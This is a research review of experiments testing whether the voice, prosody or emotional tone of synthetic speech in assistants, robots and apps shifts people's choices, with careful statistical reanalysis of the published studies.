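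| | Joey (standard) | Les (neural) | William (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F0 | 93 Hz | 122 Hz | 133 Hz |
| Standard deviation of F0 | 13 Hz | 34 Hz | 33 Hz |
| Words per minute | 100 | 150 | 180 |
| Ease of understanding | 15.7 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Enjoyment | 11.4 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| Suitability for food | 12.5 | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Listeners rated both neural voices well above Joey on all three questions, and the ratings of the two neural voices did not differ significantly. People who enjoyed a voice also tended to find it suitable (correlation 0.91), so these two questions measured almost the same thing.

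Another 101 people then took part in the choice study. For each pair of meals, they listened to both descriptions, replaying them if they wanted, and answered the question "Which option do you find more appealing?" A control group of 28 heard Joey read everything. For the other 73, Joey read one meal in each pair and a neural voice read the other. The researchers swapped the voices for part of each group and randomised the order of the meals. Swapping the voices counterbalances the meals if about equal numbers of people heard each arrangement.

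The researchers first compared how often people chose each set of meals, regardless of voice, and found no significant difference. They then compared choices for and against the meals read in the neural voices, and found a significant difference in favour of the neural voices (chi-square = 10.515 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = .033). They reported an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.27, which by convention is small to medium.

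### Were the participants counted twice?

A problem with the test is that it appears to count each person twice. Dubiel and colleagues report 146 observations, but only 73 people heard two different voices. Their test on the whole sample likewise has 202 observations for 101 participants.

The likely explanation is that each person appears in the table once for each voice. Let n₀ be the number of people who never chose the meal in the neural voice, n₁ the number who chose it once, and so on up to n₄. Someone who chose the neural voice three times out of four must have chosen Joey once. The second row of the table is then the first row in reverse:

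| Times chosen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural voice | n₀ | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
| Joey | n₄ | n₃ | n₂ | n₁ | n₀ |

A table with two rows and five columns has 4 degrees of freedom, as reported. The reported effect size is also correct, since √(10.515 / 146) is 0.27.

A chi-square test assumes that the observations are independent, but here the second row adds no information. For a mirrored table, the formula simplifies to

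chi-square = 2 × [(n₄ − n₀)² / (n₄ + n₀) + (n₃ − n₁)² / (n₃ + n₁)]

The part in square brackets is the correct statistic for testing whether people favoured one voice over the other, and it has 2 degrees of freedom. The double counting doubles this statistic, so the correct value is half of 10.515, or 5.26. The p-value then rises from .033 to about .07, which is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

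The effect may still exist. The corrected test is sensitive to any lopsided pattern, including odd ones like people choosing the neural voice either once or four times. A sign test suits the question better because it only compares how many people leaned towards the neural voice with how many leaned towards Joey. Its chi-square statistic for the same data can't be larger than 5.26, so its p-value is about .02 or higher. The p-value from a reanalysis of the individual choices could therefore fall on either side of the threshold. The evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the published p-value implies.

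The same reasoning limits the size of the effect as a share of choices, which is easier to picture than Cramér's V. The 73 people made 292 choices. If their totals varied about as much as they would with four independent choices each, a statistic of 5.26 means that people chose the options read by neural voices at most about 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if voice made no difference. The share could be higher if each person was unusually consistent in which voice they favoured. An advantage of seven percentage points would still matter to a company that sells meals.

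### What the voices had in common and what they didn't

Even if the effect is real, it came from replacing one voice with another, which changed the speaker, synthesis method, average pitch, pitch variation and pace all at once. Dubiel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these was responsible, and that the exact role of prosody remains an open question.

At 100 words a minute, Joey needs about 5.4 seconds to read the nine-word grilled cod option, while William needs 3. Joey's pitch also varied less, by about 14 per cent of its average compared with 25 to 28 per cent for the neural voices. Either difference could have made Joey sound dull. The confidence account that Guyer and colleagues describe makes no clear prediction about this comparison, because Joey's low pitch should have helped it and its slow pace should have hurt it.

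Differences in comprehension might also explain the result. In sentence-by-sentence ratings of ease of understanding, Joey scored 3.1 out of 5, and the neural voices scored 3.8 and 4.0. Dubiel and colleagues suggest that the slow pace may have made the descriptions harder to remember. They doubt that people failed to understand Joey, because companies have used the voice widely for years. But Joey may still have taken more effort to follow. If so, people favored the options read by the neural voices because those voices were clearer, and a clear voice with a flat delivery might have worked just as well.

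The paper's abstract goes further and states that engagement, ease of understanding and suitability "directly translate" into influence on choices. Lead author Mateusz Dubiel repeats this in the University of Luxembourg's *How synthetic voices can influence your choices* (2024). The experiments don't establish this, because one set of people rated the voices and another chose the meals, so nobody could check whether people who enjoyed a voice more were also more likely to follow it. Comparing the voices themselves gives only three data points, and two are nearly identical. Joey did worst on every rating and also on choices, but that could have happened even if the ratings had nothing to do with the choices.

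Joey was also the only concatenative voice, so the result may apply to older synthetic voices in general or only to Joey. The result for neural voices is a little more secure, because people's choices did not differ significantly between Les and William.

Finally, the setting made an effect more likely. The researchers picked food because people decide about it with little thought, and they wouldn't expect the same result when someone already clearly prefers one option. Nobody paid for a meal or ate one. Most assistants read a whole menu in one voice, so the closest real case is a service where competing sellers use their own voices.

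### Did people know that the voice mattered?

After choosing, participants rated how much each of seven factors had influenced them, on a scale from 1 ("Not Influential at all") to 5 ("Really Influential"). Six concerned the food, such as its ingredients, novelty and healthiness, and the seventh was how the assistant had presented the options. Among participants who heard two voices, presentation had the lowest average rank and a mean rating of 2.95. Dubiel and colleagues conclude that users may underestimate the influence of a voice, and the University of Luxembourg tells the public that this could make them vulnerable to manipulation.

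The ratings don't clearly show whether participants were aware of the voice's influence. Presentation ranked significantly below ingredients, familiarity and good past experiences with similar dishes, but not significantly below the other three factors. Its mean rating of 2.95 was almost exactly the middle of the scale, so participants did not dismiss the voice. Those who heard two voices also gave presentation more weight than the control group did (p = .017), as we would expect if they were partly aware of its influence. The researchers advise caution about this comparison because the group sizes were very unequal.

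We can't say that people underestimate the voice's influence without knowing how large it was. If people chose the options read by neural voices 57 per cent of the time, the voices changed on balance about seven choices in every hundred, or roughly one meal for every four participants. The ingredients mattered more for most people most of the time, so a middling rating for the voice's influence seems about right.

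A better test is whether the people who followed the neural voice most often also reported more influence. Dubiel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between the rating for presentation and the number of choices for the neural voice. It wasn't significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.42, so people may have had moderate insight into the voice's influence. The correlation was close to zero for a separate question about whether the style of presentation was important for making decisions. The wording is also ambiguous, because "the way in which the assistant presented the options" could refer to the description as well as the voice, though most people in pretests took it to mean the voice.

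### Five ways of speaking in Mandarin

Zhang and colleagues set out to test a wider range of voices. They used a commercial synthesis engine from the Chinese company Xunfei to make female Mandarin voices in a neutral style and five others, which they designed with particular tricks in mind:

- authoritative, with a slow pace and low pitch;
- friendly, with a moderate pace and slightly raised pitch;
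- emotional, with highly variable pitch;
- urgent, with a fast pace and raised pitch;
- uncertain, with a slow pace and frequent pauses.

Each of the five came in a normal and an exaggerated version. In a preliminary study, 24 people listened to the recordings and tried to name the style. They were right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing among six styles. They could hardly tell the normal versions from the exaggerated ones, and were right 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

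The main study had 36 participants, who used a website that imitated voice shopping and question-answering. In some tasks they clicked one of several options, and the researchers recorded how often they picked a target option. In other tasks they rated their intention to buy or their trust in a statement on a seven-point scale. The researchers took the statements for the question-answering tasks from collections of political, environmental and medical claims, and checked that they were false. Everyone took part in all the conditions, and the materials were rotated between conditions.

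The authoritative voice had the most striking effect. In shopping, people chose the target 2.9 per cent of the time when the neutral voice read it, 35.3 per cent with the normal authoritative voice and 61.7 per cent with the exaggerated one. In question-answering, the share rose from 22.7 per cent to 77.3 per cent with the normal version and 76.4 per cent with the exaggerated one. The emotional voice raised it from 27.2 to 81.8 per cent, and the friendly voice from 34.8 to 55.9 per cent.

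### Where "+2027.6%" comes from

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the voices changed behaviour by up to "+2027.6%". This is the rise from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent, divided by the starting value:

(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 = 20.276

In shopping, the rise is 58.8 percentage points. In question-answering, the authoritative voice produced a similar rise of 54.6 points, but it started from 22.7 per cent, so the relative increase is only 240.5 per cent. The relative increases differ so much mainly because almost nobody chose the shopping target in the neutral voice.

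The shares of 2.9, 35.3 and 61.7 per cent would fit 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If those were the counts, the headline percentage increase depends on one person's choice. If one more participant had picked the target in the neutral voice, the baseline would have been 5.9 per cent and the increase about 950 per cent. If nobody had, the increase would have been infinite. With one choice in 34, the true baseline could also be as high as 15 per cent, which would make the increase about 300 per cent. The jump from 1 to 21 choices is much too large to be luck, but the percentage increase is too imprecise to mean much.

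The absolute shifts are also very large. The authoritative voice added about 2.5 to the log-odds in question-answering and 4.0 in shopping. A rise from 50 to 57 per cent, the most that seems likely in the study of meals, adds about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues changed the style of voices from a single engine, whereas Dubiel and colleagues compared a plainly robotic voice with lifelike ones, so it is surprising that Zhang and colleagues found an effect around ten times as large.

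Part of the gap may come from the contrast between voices. The researchers gave the target a special voice, while the neutral voice apparently read the alternatives. In the baseline, every option was read neutrally. The authoritative target therefore stood out because its voice was different, regardless of its style, and participants may also have taken the change of voice as a hint about the expected answer. This would still be an effect of delivery on choice, but it would not show that authority in particular persuades. The researchers could have tested this by using a second neutral voice for the target, one as different from the first as the authoritative voice was.

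### The styles that backfired

The effects on the rating tasks were far smaller, and some were the opposite of what was intended. The table gives mean ratings for the tasks in which the voice was meant to encourage a purchase or make a false statement more believable.

| Measure | Style | Neutral voice | Styled voice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | Emotional | 3.12 | 3.76 | +0.64 |
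| Intention to buy | Friendly | 2.88 | 3.23 | +0.35 |
| Intention to buy | Urgent | 3.50 | 3.74 | +0.24 |
| Trust in a false statement | Emotional | 4.97 | 5.20 | +0.23 |
| Trust in a false statement | Friendly | 4.91 | 4.42 | −0.49 |
| Trust in a false statement | Urgent | 4.78 | 3.85 | −0.93 |

The urgent voice lowered trust in the speaker by nearly one point. One participant questioned the information because the friendly voice seemed too casual for the subject, and another compared overly friendly voices to sales pitches. Because the statements were false, people were better off with the voices that made them more skeptical.

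Exaggerating a style often removed the gain from its normal version. The exaggerated urgent voice lowered the intention to buy to 3.24, below the score for the neutral reading. "When it became too intense, I developed a sense of resistance," one participant said. The exaggerated emotional voice gave only about a sixth of the benefit of the normal one. Across the three styles, intensity had no significant effect on the intention to buy, although the styles differed significantly from one another.

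Another set of tasks used the voice to discourage returns and bad reviews, or to influence how much people believed a piece of information. In shopping, the friendly voice raised ratings from 3.29 to 3.85, while the normal uncertain voice lowered them from 3.23 to 2.88. In question-answering, the emotional voice lowered trust from 4.41 to 3.47, and the friendly voice lowered it from 4.27 to 3.73. It is harder to tell whether these two drops in trust count as failures, because the stated aim of this set of tasks was to get people to discount something.

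Zhang and colleagues conclude that no style works everywhere, and the results support this. The urgent voice raised the intention to buy but lowered trust, which makes it less plausible that its prosodic features have a fixed persuasive value. Listeners seem to judge whether a manner of speaking suits the occasion.

### One neutral voice, several baselines

In the purchase task, the same neutral voice scored 2.88 in the comparison with the friendly style, 3.12 with the emotional style and 3.50 with the urgent style, though its ratings should have been about the same in all three. The 0.62-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings is nearly as large as the largest effect of any voice on that task, which was 0.64.

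Choices also varied between neutral readings. In question-answering, the share of people choosing the target in the neutral voice ranged from 22.7 to 34.8 per cent. Something other than the voice caused this difference of 12 percentage points, probably the particular products and statements or chance. The rises of 55 points are much larger than that difference. The friendly voice's rise of 21 points is less certain, and most of the differences in ratings are no larger than those between neutral readings.

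The words may have varied as well. Zhang and colleagues say they tested voice "without directly manipulating the text", but they also say they minimally adjusted the texts to avoid stylistic mismatches with the voices. This is sensible for imitating a real product, but it is a serious drawback for measuring the effect of delivery, because a sentence reworded to sound authoritative might persuade people in any voice.

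The sample is also limited. The researchers found participants through personal contacts. The average age was 22.6, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years, and nearly everyone was between 19 and 26, so the results can't show whether older people would respond in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found no significant overall effect of age and nevertheless take the lack of demographic effects as proof that the results generalise.

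### What the recordings actually contained

Zhang and colleagues measured the acoustics of their recordings, which makes it possible to check the labels. Some of the figures are surprising.

| Recording | Average F0 | Onsets per second | Loudness | Harmonics-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 248 Hz | 4.6 | 67.9 dB | 16.9 dB |
| Authoritative, normal | 238 Hz | 4.0 | 69.2 dB | 11.7 dB |
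| Authoritative, exaggerated | 222 Hz | 3.9 | 68.9 dB | 12.6 dB |
| Emotional, normal | 323 Hz | 4.0 | 69.5 dB | 12.1 dB |
| Emotional, exaggerated | 293 Hz | 3.8 | 69.4 dB | 13.3 dB |
| Friendly, normal | 225 Hz | 3.9 | 68.3 dB | 17.2 dB |
| Urgent, normal | 246 Hz | 4.4 | 71.0 dB | 15.5 dB |
| Urgent, exaggerated | 295 Hz | 4.2 | 61.4 dB | 14.3 dB |
| Uncertain, normal | 242 Hz | 3.9 | 68.7 dB | 16.7 dB |

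An onset is the start of a burst of sound, roughly a syllable. Measured by onsets, the urgent voice was slower than the neutral one, although it was meant to be fast, and its exaggerated version was slower still. That exaggerated version was also the quietest recording, although it was meant to have extra volume. The friendly voice was meant to have a raised pitch, but its normal version was 23 Hz below neutral. The exaggerated emotional voice had a lower and slightly less variable pitch than the normal one, so an exaggerated version is not always a stronger form of the normal voice.

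The onset counts may be unreliable. The exaggerated urgent recordings totaled 502 seconds and the neutral ones 573, so if both contained the same texts, the urgent voice was faster after all. But multiplying the onset rates by the durations gives about a fifth fewer onsets for the urgent voice. Either the texts differed or the software missed syllables in rapid speech. Either way, we can't conclude that the urgent voice's pace caused people's reaction to it.

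The harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of a voice with the noise in it, matters more here. Low values tend to go with hoarseness. The authoritative and emotional voices, which had the largest effects on choices, had ratios four to five decibels below the neutral voice's, a difference in timbre. The researchers started from different ready-made voices in the Xunfei engine and then adjusted pitch and speed, so these listeners may have been responding to what sounded like a different woman.

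The closest thing to a test of prosody is an unplanned comparison, in Zhang and colleagues' study, of the normal friendly and uncertain voices. The two were nearly identical on every measure of timbre, as if they came from the same speaker, and had the same onset rate. The uncertain voice was 16 Hz higher and paused for 37.9 per cent of the time, against 34.9 per cent for the friendly one. Yet in the task about returns and reviews, friendly readings raised ratings and uncertain ones lowered them, as described above. Pauses and pitch movement may well be the reason. But these are ratings, not choices, the changes are about as large as the unexplained differences between baselines, and small changes in wording could have contributed.

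### Noticing a voice is different from suspecting it

Unlike the people who chose meals, many of the Mandarin listeners said the voice had affected them. In interviews after the shopping tasks, between 14 and 22 of the 36 participants, depending on the task, said the voice was important, and the numbers for question-answering were similar. Six said it often outweighed the content. When Zhang and colleagues asked the participants to identify the styles, they were right 76.1 per cent of the time. They found the emotional voice easiest to recognise and the authoritative voice, which had strongly influenced their choices, hardest.

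Participants gave these answers after watching recordings of their own sessions and talking about the voices for up to half an hour. People who discuss a voice for that long will probably give it more credit than people who rate it once in a list of seven factors. The studies' results could therefore differ more because of the questions than because of the listeners.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless stress that the voices worked without arousing suspicion. Some participants noticed a change but took it for a normal feature of voice shopping or news reading. One at first thought they might have misheard, but by the second time was sure there were several voices. So people can hear that a voice is different, and even admit that it influenced them, without asking why the designer chose it. Neither study measured whether listeners who do ask become harder to influence.

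### From a different voice to a different delivery

Together, the experiments make it likely that the voice reading an option can affect how often people choose it. The English study used counterbalanced options, but the effect it found was modest and statistically uncertain. The Mandarin study found effects too large to be chance, but had less control over the words and over what made the target stand out. Both studies provide only limited evidence about pitch, pace or pauses, because no choice in either depended on prosody alone.

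Dubiel and colleagues' materials could be used for a stricter test. William could read both meals with the same pitch contour, one at 180 words a minute and the other at 100. In another version, the pace could stay the same and the pitch could vary as little as Joey's. If neither change affected people's choices, timbre or sound quality would be the more likely cause of the original result. Leschanowsky and colleagues made a similar change when they altered the speed of one word in a permission request.

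Such a test would have to be much larger than the original study, which had 292 choices. Detecting a shift from 50 to 57 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 400 independent choices. If pace accounted for half of that shift, detecting its contribution would take about 1,600.

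## Does changing the delivery of a single synthetic voice shift choices?

A few experiments have kept the same synthetic voice and changed only how it spoke. The smallest change was to speed up one word in a request for personal data, and the largest were to give the voice a different emotion or the intonation of Steve Jobs. Most of the results suggest that delivery affects what people do, but few are statistically secure, and the most tightly controlled experiment did not find the effect it was designed to detect.

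### A faster "Accept" or a faster "Decline"

That experiment is the second study by Leschanowsky and colleagues, which they preregistered. The 594 participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. They heard an imaginary app called Fitness Buddy ask for their data in a female British voice. The recording lasted about 18 seconds and ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and participants then clicked one of two buttons. There were three requests of increasing intrusiveness:

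| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, besides fitness goals | Gender | Weight | Medical history |
| Purpose | The service | The service and special offers | The service and any other use deemed helpful |
| Shared with | Nobody | Third parties in Europe | Third parties worldwide |
| Kept for | The interaction only | 6 months | 10 years |

Each request had three versions of the final sentence: one at normal speed, one with a faster "Decline" and one with a faster "Accept". Each participant heard one of the nine recordings.

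The text-to-speech system builds its audio from short frames of about 11.6 milliseconds and predicts how many frames each speech sound will last. For the word "bat", it might predict two frames for the "b", four for the vowel and one for the "t". Scaling these numbers before the system generates the audio makes the word longer or shorter. At the speaker's average pace, a two-syllable word like "accept" takes 36 frames, or about 0.42 seconds. Speaking it 20 per cent faster takes 30 frames, which is about 0.07 seconds shorter.

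The researchers chose a 20 per cent change after their listening tests because it was easier to hear than a 10 per cent change and the words still sounded natural. A company trying to hide the change might choose a smaller one.

They expected the slower of the two words to stand out and attract choices. A faster "Decline" should therefore raise acceptance, and a faster "Accept" should lower it. These are the shares of people who accepted:

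| Request | Normal speed | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intrusiveness | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Medium intrusiveness | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| High intrusiveness | 25% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The content of the request mattered much more than the speed of either word. None of the three planned tests of speed, one for each level of intrusiveness, was significant, even before correction for multiple tests (p = .380, .193 and .594). For the requests of low and medium intrusiveness, acceptance was highest with the faster "Accept", which was predicted to reduce it. Only the highly intrusive request showed the predicted order.

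These tests could easily have missed a real effect. With about 65 people per recording, a comparison of two recordings has 80 per cent power only for differences of about 24 percentage points or more. For the medium request, acceptance was 16 points higher with the faster "Accept". The published percentages and test statistic are consistent with 29 acceptances out of 52 with the faster version and 31 out of 78 at normal speed. Those counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1 to +33 points, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

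### The analysis that found an effect

Leschanowsky and colleagues then analysed all 594 answers together. Because both altered versions seemed to raise acceptance, they combined the two and compared them with the normal version. This time the difference was significant (p = .047). The estimated effect was 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise acceptance of the medium request from 40 to about 50 per cent.

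This is much weaker evidence than a planned test would be. The researchers originally predicted that the two changes would push people in opposite directions, so merging them made sense only after seeing the data. If the results had looked different, they could have made some other comparison. Correcting for just two comparisons would raise the p-value to .094.

The result also depends on the model's assumption that acceptance falls by equal steps in log-odds as the request becomes more intrusive. Acceptance actually fell by about 2.4 from the low to the medium request, but by only about 0.9 from the medium to the high one, so the model overpredicts acceptance of the medium request by about ten percentage points. Judging by counts reconstructed from the percentages, people who heard the medium request were also somewhat more likely to be in the normal-speed group, so part of this shortfall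 appears in the model as an effect of the normal voice. Treating the three requests as separate categories gives a p-value of roughly .1.

A later model added other participant characteristics and gave p = .036 for the merged group. The researchers arrived at this model by removing nonsignificant predictors, so its result isn't independent confirmation.

They explain the unexpected pattern by suggesting that people are more likely to weigh two options when both are spoken evenly. When the reading is uneven, they argue, people fall back on habit, which for app permissions often means accepting. In support, they point out that people who liked trying new technology accepted more often, while those with a more rational decision-making style accepted less often. But these patterns describe the sample as a whole and don't show that uneven speech made anyone reflect less.

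If changing the delivery had shifted choices, the content of the request should have mattered less to people who heard an altered version. The results show no clear sign of this. Acceptance fell from the low to the high request by 62 points at normal speed, 57 points with the faster "Decline" and 70 points with the faster "Accept". The researchers advise caution about their finding.

The idea is still worth testing because counterbalancing alone would miss such an effect. If any imbalance makes people more likely to accept, acceptance will be the same whichever option has the fast word. Detecting the effect requires a group that hears both options read evenly, and this study had one.

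### Regret and awareness

The researchers also expected the altered versions to leave people less happy with their decision. Participants answered seven questions about regret and satisfaction, and the average score was 18 on a scale where 42 means the greatest dissatisfaction. Scores did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = .959).

Participants then rated how much the speed of "Accept" and "Decline" had contributed to their decision, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.16, a little below the middle of the scale, and again the versions did not differ significantly (p = .241). People who heard both words at normal speed rated its contribution about as high as people who heard an altered word, so the ratings are weak evidence of actual influence. They also don't show that the voice swayed people without their knowledge, because it isn't clear that it swayed them at all.

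The setting may have weakened any effect. Participants could replay the request as often as they liked, whereas Amazon's spoken consent feature times out after eight seconds. They answered by clicking buttons labelled "Accept" and "Decline" in random order, so the screen presented the options evenly even when the voice did not. The app was also imaginary, so nobody gave away any data.

### Why a comparison with text can't replace this test

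In their first study, Leschanowsky and colleagues had 343 people read or listen to similar requests. People were less willing to accept the medium request when they heard it (p = .042 after correction), and the differences at the other two levels were not significant. Like the earlier comparisons of voice with text, this study changed the modality, so it can't show how one spoken delivery of a request compares with another.

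The same problem affects a study of prosody in product recommendations. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), 212 people interacted with an agent that recommended a camera. The study compared text, a standard synthetic voice and a voice whose prosody matched what the user already knew. People normally stress the part of a sentence that is new to the listener. If a user has just asked for a light camera, an assistant that replies "This light camera has a strong zoom" should stress "zoom" and not "light".

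People had a more positive attitude towards the brand after using the agent with matched prosody than after using the text agent. Voorveld and colleagues attribute this to the agent seeming more human-like and its advice seeming more personal. They could vary the agent but not these impressions directly, so whether the impressions led to the better attitude is less certain than the overall difference. Someone who already likes the brand may also think better of the agent.

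The reported advantage is over text, so the modality changed along with the prosody. Brand attitude is also different from choice, since a customer can like a brand and still buy a cheaper camera from another. Well-placed stress makes speech easier to follow, so an advantage for this voice might come from clarity rather than an appealing tone.

### An excited voice in a shop

In November 2019, 213 students spent real money in a shopping experiment by Carolin Kaiser and René Schallner of the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM), according to NIM's *Artificial Voices in Human Choices*. The researchers trained a synthesizer on 29 hours of general German speech, then on two hours of recordings by one actress, so that it could speak in a happy, excited or uninvolved tone. German-speaking students recognised the tone in 90 per cent of sentences. Online workers who knew no German recognised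 it in 71 per cent, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing, so the sound alone conveyed much of the emotion.

In *Der Ton macht den Einkauf zum Erlebnis* ("The tone makes shopping an experience"; Kaiser and Schallner, 2020), each student had ten euros to buy an eraser, a pen and a notepad in an online shop. Each product also came in a more expensive premium version. At the checkout, the shop offered an optional electrical item. Students kept whatever they bought and received the rest of the money in cash. One group shopped without a voice, and the others heard either the synthetic voice or recorded human speech.

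The excited tone had the clearest effect on buying. Students who heard it bought the special offer more impulsively, chose more premium products and spent more overall. Their heart rates, measured by a sensor, also rose more than those of students who heard the other tones. The happy tone produced the most trust and satisfaction. Kaiser and Schallner explain this as emotional contagion, in which listeners begin to feel the emotion they hear. Contagion would be another way for sound to affect choice, and it wouldn't require listeners to think the voice was confident or competent.

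The laboratory results warrant some caution. If the students were divided evenly among no voice and three tones of each kind of speech, each group had only about 30 people. The study also measured many outcomes, including spending, trust and satisfaction, and Kaiser and Schallner called for more data to confirm the findings. Two years later, Kaiser and Schallner (2022) wrote more carefully in *The impact of emotional voice assistants on consumers' shopping attitude and behavior* that people in the laboratory "seemed to buy more impulsively".

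That paper also reports an online repeat with 1,000 students, who heard only the synthetic voice. The excited tone again made them significantly more impulsive about the special offer. This is the best evidence that changing how one synthetic voice speaks can affect buying, because it tested a specific earlier result on a much larger sample. However, "impulsiveness" could mean either how strongly people felt the urge to buy or how many bought.

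We also can't tell from the experiment which part of the tone mattered. An excited actress speaks faster and at a higher pitch, but her voice may also become tenser or brighter, so timbre may have changed along with prosody even though the speaker stayed the same.

### A robot with Steve Jobs's intonation

In *Speech Melody Matters*, Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues changed prosody more directly, by editing finished recordings of one male American voice from the open-source synthesizer Mary TTS. They made two versions of each recording, one resembling the way Steve Jobs gave speeches and the other resembling Mark Zuckerberg's delivery. The Jobs version was faster, louder and higher-pitched, with a wider pitch range, more emphatic stress and shorter pauses. The Zuckerberg version contained more hesitations. Some of these seem to have been fillers such as "uh", which a verbatim transcript would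 show, so the content was not quite identical. The editing did not change the speaker's voice quality, and neither version sounded like the man it imitated.

In the first experiment, a small robot in an online video asked 209 people to do it a favour by filling in the supposedly longer of two questionnaires, which were actually the same length. With the Jobs version, 79 per cent agreed, compared with 72 per cent for the Zuckerberg version. The difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval about −5 to +19 percentage points).

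In the second, two robots recommended competing sights for an imaginary trip to Paris. Fifteen people each made seven choices, and the researchers swapped the voices between the robots for half of them. People followed the Jobs robot 59 per cent of the time. Fischer and colleagues report this as significant (t = 2.11 with 14 degrees of freedom, p = .043), but those values of t and degrees of freedom give p = .053. The published p-value is close to what 28 degrees of freedom would give, which suggests that the analysis counted each person twice, as in the study of meals read by different voices.

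In the third experiment, a large service robot told 31 students about healthy living and then offered to measure their blood pressure. Afterwards they could take fruit or sweets from a bowl. Among those who heard the Jobs version, 44 per cent chose fruit, compared with 33 per cent of the others (apparently 7 out of 16 and 5 out of 15), but the difference was not significant. Everyone agreed to the blood pressure check, and everyone who went on to another experiment upstairs took the stairs, so these measures could not show any influence.

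Fischer and colleagues also combined the first and third experiments and report that the Jobs version was significantly more persuasive (chi-square = 3.5, one-tailed p = .03). The published counts do not reproduce this result. They total 87 of 117 people for the Jobs version and 83 of 123 for the Zuckerberg version, which gives a chi-square of about 1.4 and a one-tailed p-value of about .12.

The ratings were much more consistent than the choices. In all three experiments, people rated the Jobs version as significantly more enthusiastic, charming and passionate. But there was no significant difference in how "persuasive" or "convincing" they found it. A designer who tests a new voice only by asking people what they think of it could therefore greatly overestimate how much it influences behaviour.

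### Following a voice the wrong way

In *Computer-Generated Speaker Charisma and Its Effects on Human Actions*, Niebuhr and Michalsky (2019) used the same two styles in a driving experiment. They asked 30 residents of Sønderborg, Denmark, to test a navigation system on a drive from the marina to the university campus, but secretly controlled the system. About halfway, it began to give wrong directions, which got worse until the only way to reach the campus was to turn around.

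Drivers followed the system significantly longer when it spoke in the style of Steve Jobs. They also rated it more trustworthy and were more interested in buying it. The drivers knew the town, so they were weighing the system's directions against their own knowledge, not just choosing between equally good options.

Still, with only 30 drivers, a few unusually patient people could make a large difference to the results. The drivers also believed they were testing a product, and some may have obeyed out of politeness or curiosity. Drivers might give up sooner if they were late for work.

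### Experiments that found no effect

Other experiments with expressive robot speech found no effect. Fischer and colleagues describe one in their review of earlier work. Bilge Mutlu made a robot's synthetic speech livelier, but this did not make the robot more persuasive. All the other verbal and nonverbal cues in that research had an effect.

*Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) compared monotonous and expressive readings of the same words. People were no more likely to say they would follow the robot's advice after hearing the expressive reading. However, listeners found that reading only marginally more expressive, so the difference may have been too small to have an effect.

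Fischer and colleagues offer the related explanation that both experiments changed mainly pitch, whereas persuasive speakers also differ in pace, loudness, stress and pauses. This would fit the results for excited speech and for the Jobs style, where many features changed together. But it makes the theory harder to disprove, since any null result could mean that the experimenters changed too few features.

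In *Persuasive Synthetic Speech*, Dubiel, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues (2020) also found a gap between ratings and behaviour when they compared two voices in a flight-booking task. People rated the voice trained on debaters' speech as more truthful than the one trained on audiobooks, but followed its recommendations no more often.

### How large the effects might be

The table compares the experiments that counted choices. The intervals are calculated from the published figures, and the result for the Paris sights assumes the reported t-value is correct.

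| Experiment | Choice | Change in share | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leschanowsky and colleagues, faster "Accept" | Accept the medium request | 39.7% to 55.8% | +16 (−1 to +33) |
| Leschanowsky and colleagues, faster "Decline" | Accept the medium request | 39.7% to 44.3% | +5 (−12 to +21) |
| Fischer and colleagues, Jobs style | Take the long questionnaire | 72% to 79% | +7 (−5 to +19) |
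| Fischer and colleagues, Jobs style | Visit the recommended sight | 50% (no effect) to 59% | +9 (0 to +18) |
| Fischer and colleagues, Jobs style | Take fruit | 33% to 44% | +10 (−24 to +44) |

Every estimate is positive, but no interval clearly excludes zero. The three effects of the Jobs style are between 0.35 and 0.44 in log-odds, which would raise the probability of a choice from 50 to about 60 per cent. The merged analysis of the permission requests gives a similar figure, 0.40. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the merged analysis averages two changes that were supposed to have opposite effects, and the result in the first row of the table contradicts the hypothesis it was meant to test.

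These effects are all far smaller than those Zhang and colleagues found in Mandarin, where the authoritative voice added 2.5 to 4.0 to the log-odds. The Mandarin voices differed in timbre as well as style, and the target option stood out from the others. The comparison suggests that most of the Mandarin effect did not come from prosody, though the studies' tasks and listeners differed too much to be sure.

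A marked change in the style of a single synthetic voice, with pitch, pace, stress and loudness all changing together, can make it seem more enthusiastic and probably influences some behaviour. There is no good evidence yet that changing one feature, such as the speed of a word or the range of pitch, reliably shifts choices in a predictable direction. However, most of these studies were too small to rule out a shift of ten percentage points. Detecting one takes about 388 people in each group when half would choose the option anyway, and only the online shop study came close, with about 330 people for each tone.

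## Do human and machine-generated voices move listeners in the same way?

Most research on persuasive voices has used human speakers, and it includes some of the best evidence that delivery can change what people choose. Whether these findings apply to voice assistants depends on why listeners responded. A machine that makes the same sound should have the same effect if listeners responded to the sound alone, but it may not if they were drawing conclusions about the person speaking.

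### Are fast talkers more persuasive?

In 1976, Miller, Maruyama and colleagues had speakers talk quickly or slowly, and found that fast talkers seemed more credible and were more persuasive. In 1979, Apple, Streeter and Krauss altered the pitch and pace of recorded voices, and listeners judged speakers less truthful when their voices were slow or high-pitched. Truthfulness is an impression of the speaker, which is different from an attitude (an opinion of what the speaker recommends) or a choice (what the listener then does).

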